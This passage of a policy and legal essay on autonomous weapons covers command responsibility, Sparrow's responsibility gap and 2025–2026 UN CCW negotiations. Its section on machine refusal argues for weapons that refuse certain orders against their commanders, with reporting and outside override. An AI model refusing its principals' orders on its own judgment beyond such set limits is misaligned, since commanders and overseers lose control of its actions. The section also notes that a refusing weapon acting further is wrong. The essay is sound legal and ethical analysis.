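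A determined leader might remove any of these rules. Davidson and colleagues answer that many people seize power only when they have an easy opportunity, and that repealing a safeguard takes time and alerts others. They also hope that suppliers' contracts will be harder for a government to change on its own, though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure a government can put on a supplier. Their rules seem most useful if a country adopts them before it has many autonomous weapons, while the people who would lose power can still object.

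### Whether a machine's refusal breaks the chain

A commander could fairly object that an army cannot rely on weapons that refuse orders. France renounced fully autonomous weapons partly because they would break the chain of command, and a drone that refuses a colonel's order might seem to break it too.

But an order that exceeds a superior's authority does not carry the authority of the chain of command. If a legislature has forbidden the army to use autonomous weapons against citizens, a machine that refuses an order to do so is applying a limit set by a higher authority. The French committee already has a similar requirement that a weapon be unable to leave its employment framework.

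The machine's actions after refusing matter more. Xu told his superiors that he would not command, passed the order on and did not obstruct his unit. A machine should likewise stop, report the refusal to named officers and record the reason. If it then used its guns to defend the parliament, it would be using force that nobody had ordered and breaking the chain of command, even if the cause were good.

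The objection is strongest in ordinary combat. If machines received 100,000 lawful orders in a war and wrongly rejected one in 1,000, commanders would face 100 mistaken refusals, some of them while under attack. An enemy might learn to provoke more. Ellen Nohle argues in *Reforming military obedience* (2026) that a stronger right to refuse would not weaken a country's defences, because people tend to err on the side of obedience even when no law compels them. Her argument doesn't apply to software, because how often software refuses depends on its training.

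This is a good reason to keep mandatory refusals narrow. They could cover the use of force at home and moves against courts or legislatures, where a delay of a few hours usually does less harm than it would in air defence. Somebody must also be able to correct a mistaken refusal. The safeguard is worthless if the commander who gave the order can override it alone, but if nobody can override it, the software's decision is final. A judge or a legislative committee could have the power to override a refusal, so that someone outside the commander's control would make the decision and be accountable for it.

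*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether anyone should build a weapon too dangerous to be allowed to disobey. Probably no one should build such a weapon to police a country's own cities. Even a well-designed refusal rule covers only the cases its designers foresaw, while Xu refused an order because he thought it would end in a massacre, even though his government had the legal power to give it.

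## International law on commanders and autonomous weapons

Xu Qinxian went to prison for refusing an order, but under international law soldiers can also go to prison for obeying a criminal one. Their commanders can go to prison under the rule of command responsibility. This rule assumes that a subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish, so it is hard to apply when the commander sent machines instead of people.

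In 1945 an American military commission applied a harsh version of the rule to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. It sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, without finding that he had ordered the killings. Later treaties require more proof of what the commander knew.

### The elements of command responsibility

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by people under their command, stop and report those that occur, and make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors face criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures against it when they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was coming.

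The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, has a stricter rule on knowledge. To convict a military commander under Article 28, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The commander had effective command and control of certain forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try.
3. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
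4. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
5. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

The law is more lenient toward ministers and other civilian superiors than toward military commanders. Prosecutors must show that a civilian superior knew of subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

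Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for committing a crime, alone or through somebody else, or for ordering one. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, and Russia and China have joined only the protocol. Command responsibility still binds all four as customary law, but in practice their own courts would usually have to enforce it.

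### Three ambulances on a highway

Suppose a brigade commander authorises ten armed drones to search 30 kilometres of highway from six in the morning until noon and destroy any armoured troop carriers they find. The enemy also uses that type of vehicle as an ambulance, with a red cross painted on the sides. At seven o'clock a drone destroys an ambulance full of wounded soldiers and sends pictures to headquarters. At half past ten the drones destroy two more. The law protects military ambulances as well as civilian ones, as long as nobody is using them to fight.

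The brigadier had command of her brigade. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. She can prevent a crime by recalling a drone, but she cannot punish the drone. "Forces" also ordinarily means people, and Article 87 refers expressly to "persons".

The hardest thing for prosecutors to prove would be that the forces committed a crime. If a helicopter crew had seen the red crosses on the three ambulances and fired anyway, the crew would be guilty, and the brigadier might be guilty too for letting it happen. But the ICC tries only human beings, and a drone has no criminal intent. If a drone hit the same ambulances, nobody below the brigadier would have committed a crime for which she could answer.

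(A prosecutor might find some other subordinate. If a technician had deliberately switched off the software that recognises red crosses, so as to get more hits, the technician might well be a war criminal and command responsibility would work in the normal way.)

Even if a court ignored this problem, it would have to decide what the brigadier should have known. With soldiers, that usually depends on whether she had heard of earlier crimes or threats, but with drones it might depend on whether she had read a test report. If the report was in her files and warned that the drones confused ambulances with troop carriers, she could be at fault under either treaty. If the developers never sent it, she would probably not be at fault under Article 86, but an ICC prosecutor could argue that she should have asked for it.

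Between seven o'clock and half past ten, the commander could have recalled the drones or required an officer to confirm each target. She could not have disciplined anyone for the first strike if her staff had all done their jobs properly.

A commander can also argue that the forces were too far away to control. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose fighters had murdered and raped people in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops in a foreign country. A brigadier whose drones had lost their radio link might make a similar argument. It should count for less in her case, since she chose to send weapons she might be unable to recall.

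Command responsibility could apply again one level higher. If the brigadier is herself guilty of a war crime, a general who knew what she was doing and let her continue can be liable, as her superior, for her crime.

### The brigadier's own intent

Prosecutors don't need a guilty subordinate if they charge the brigadier with attacking the ambulances herself. A drone is a weapon, so an attack she carries out with one is her own act. But the Rome Statute requires "intentionally directing" an attack at medical transport, and she meant to hit troop carriers.

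Suppose the commander had read that one in 50 vehicles the drones attacked was an ambulance. If the errors are independent and the drones make 20 attacks that morning, the chance of hitting at least one ambulance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. She took a serious risk but did not know that the drones would hit an ambulance. Over 300 attacks the chance is 99.8 per cent, and it would be harder for her to say that she did not expect it. Even so, a court might hesitate to convict. Every general who fights a long air campaign can be almost certain that some bombs will hit the wrong target, and judges do not normally treat those mistakes as intentional attacks.

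Other courts may accept less than intent. Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in the Galić case the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word covers recklessness, though not mere negligence. A national court that used the same standard for the wounded soldiers might convict the brigadier on the basis of the one-in-fifty figure. (Orenstein saw a similar problem with intent in the strike on the Minab school.)

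The pictures from seven o'clock matter most. The brigadier knew what the drones were doing if she looked at the burning red cross and let them keep targeting vehicles of the same shape for another three and a half hours, but not if a tired captain filed the pictures without showing her.

The brigadier may also have broken the law without committing a crime. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the specific thing to attack. At six in the morning the brigadier could decide that enemy troop carriers are lawful targets and could read the test results, but she could not identify a vehicle that would appear an hour later. Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty when activating the weapon. Lieber Institute's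 *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example that someone can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

This seems right, and it challenges the view that people can make all the necessary judgements before launch. But the duty extends only to what is feasible, and lawyers will disagree about what that means. A commander with a working video link could feasibly have had an officer look at each vehicle first.

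### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thought the difficulty went deeper than the wording of treaties. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. He considered three candidates for blame and rejected each.

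The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns will do things they could not predict. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the machine, but if it makes its own choices, the officer's orders did not determine what it did. The machine cannot be responsible either, because responsibility requires that somebody could punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

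Sparrow also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because we owe even our enemies this respect. He concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong if nobody can be responsible for what they do. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be blamed themselves.

One reply is that the commander is at fault for using an unpredictable weapon at all. This works against the extreme version of Sparrow's machine, because a brigadier who releases something that might bomb prisoners for reasons of its own has committed a grave wrong before it drops a bomb. The reply also fits Sassòli's view that autonomy does not break the causal chain.

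The reply is weaker for a weapon that is usually reliable. Suppose testers had found one wrong vehicle in 10,000, the brigadier had chosen an empty road, and the drones hit an ambulance anyway. It would be unfair to punish her. Sparrow would say that this leaves nobody responsible for the death. But soldiers also make honest mistakes that kill people, and in many of these cases, such as the Tornado shootdown, nobody is to blame either.

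In the hard cases between these two, an army knows the error rate and accepts it. The brigadier is then morally responsible for accepting an error rate of one ambulance in 50, so Sparrow's gap seems narrower in ethics than he thought. But criminal law is designed to deal with particular killings, so the gap there seems wider than his critics admit.

Another reply is that machines keep better records than soldiers do. A drone can store the image it captured at seven o'clock, its software's confidence score, and the limits the brigadier had set. A frightened gunner may misremember the scene in good faith, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Good records would show whether the brigadier had read the test report and when the images reached her. They wouldn't make her guilty if she had done nothing wrong, and they might not explain why the software failed to detect a red cross. The army that launched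 the drone also owns the records and can withhold them, as the Pentagon has withheld its Minab report.

States remain liable even when no individual is. Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. Nobody has to prove what a commander intended. This may be the most useful rule for the families of the dead, but they can rarely enforce it themselves, because foreign states usually have immunity in national courts and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the Court over the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. It agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of those killed but did not accept legal liability. The payment came nearly eight years after the shootdown and had no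 consequences for any officer. State liability can therefore compensate for a wrong while giving commanders little reason to read a weapon's test report.

### How "human" moved around a sentence

Diplomats have tried to deal with the problem partly by requiring a human chain of command. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After three informal meetings of experts, its member states decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

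In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed. One calls for ensuring accountability by operating such weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The Hague Regulations of 1907 already required militias to have a commander responsible for his subordinates if they wanted the rights of lawful fighters.

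The United States used nearly the same phrase in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The declaration isn't binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers all military AI, including software that only advises, so it applies to systems like Maven that the Geneva talks mostly leave out. *United States unveils political declaration on responsible military use of artificial intelligence* mentions wrongly identifying civilians as lawful targets among the errors such systems might cause.

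The experts in Geneva worked from a draft that their chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the phrase twice, once without the word "human". An earlier summary, described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, put the words in a different order.

| Text | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "responsible chain of human command and control" | Accountability for weapons |
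| Political Declaration, 2023 | "responsible human chain of command and control" | Accountability for military AI |
| Earlier chair's summary | "chain of responsible command and control by human operators and commander" | Applying the law of armed conflict |
| December 2025 draft, on control | "responsible chain of command and control" | Operating the weapons |
| December 2025 draft, on accountability | "responsible chain of human command and control" | Accountability of individuals |

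The missing word probably matters little, because the next sentence requires a human to assess the legal obligations. But a determined government might argue that software could fill some positions in the chain of command as long as a person was at the top. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, insisted that chains of command "will and must always be human". According to a UN transcript, Greece also wanted human judgement and control to be exercised through a human chain of command, although it preferred earlier wording.

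No version of the phrase would have saved the ambulances, because a human brigadier gave the order and human officers passed it on, all within a responsible chain of command.

The December draft's practical measures would have helped more. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, much as a French commander sets an employment framework. The brigadier had set the first three limits. If she had also capped the number of attacks at one until an officer had checked the pictures, the drones would have destroyed one ambulance instead of three. Under another measure, people should be able to switch the weapon off in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that nobody could recall might therefore comply if it destroyed itself at noon.

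The draft also prohibits using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The brigadier might argue that she anticipated the effects exactly, at one ambulance in 50. A tribunal ought to reject that argument because she could not say which vehicle would be the fiftieth, but the draft doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

### The expert text of September 2026

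On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement whose legal status is unsettled.

It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together", able to find, choose and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The brigadier's drones would fit this description, as would many weapons that France calls partially autonomous. The December draft had said explicitly that a weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

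Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording, "operating together", may cover too much. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a separate program may identify it, and the nearest drone may attack, so the parts that make up the "system" could change from one strike to the next. A program might then need the same legal review as a weapon merely because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, though, the wider reading would help those worried about targeting software, which weapons rules otherwise tend to miss.

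The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the July draft of this report was strong enough for treaty negotiations but incomplete. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC wanted states to keep the requirements for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons, and to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The ICRC doubted that such weapons could reliably recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, and feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

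The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus, by contrast, is a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time a drone arrives. Neither rule would have protected the three ambulances, because the drones were searching for troop carriers, which are military by nature. Their safety depended on whether the drones could distinguish ambulances from troop carriers, and therefore on the testing and reliability rules that the ICRC wanted to preserve.

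Governments disagreed about what they had achieved. When the chair presented the report a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another UN transcript records Turkey's earlier statement that the text set no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control.

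### What the November conference decided

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to turn the experts' work into a treaty. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

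The main positions, taken mostly from statements in the autumn, were these.

| State or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Existing law is enough, so no new binding instrument |
| China | A mandate that all members can accept |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support that keeps the September consensus |
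| Turkey | The experts' text must not become the basis for a binding instrument |
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol as soon as possible |
| Red Cross | Negotiate a binding treaty in 2027, with the two extra rules |

Russia also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce harm in war. The claim has some basis, since a good sensor might notice a red cross that a frightened gunner would miss. But it supports setting standards that a weapon has to meet, and Russia opposed any new restrictions.

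The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone from the text.

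States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It and the UN Secretary-General had called the conference the clearest path to such a mandate (ICRC, 2026).

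JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), like Løvold, blames both American and Russian opposition. Løvold openly favours a treaty. He says both governments gradually weakened the text over the week, but the specific objections he reports from the final night are Russian, and he is vaguer about what the Americans did then.

Løvold thinks that states which want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, agreeing on a total ban outside the CCW after failing to get one through it. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and if they stayed out of a drone treaty, it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons. It might still influence what their allies buy and what their own officers regard as normal.

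Even a protocol might not have been enough to convict the brigadier. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines requires states to punish people who break its rules and "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians. If diplomats copied that clause for drones, prosecutors would again have to argue about whether recklessness counts as wilful. A clearer rule would make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without limits on its time, area and number of attacks, or to leave it running after learning that it had hit a protected target. Prosecutors could then try the brigadier for launching the weapon at six o'clock and leaving it running after seven, without having to prove that she meant to burn an ambulance.
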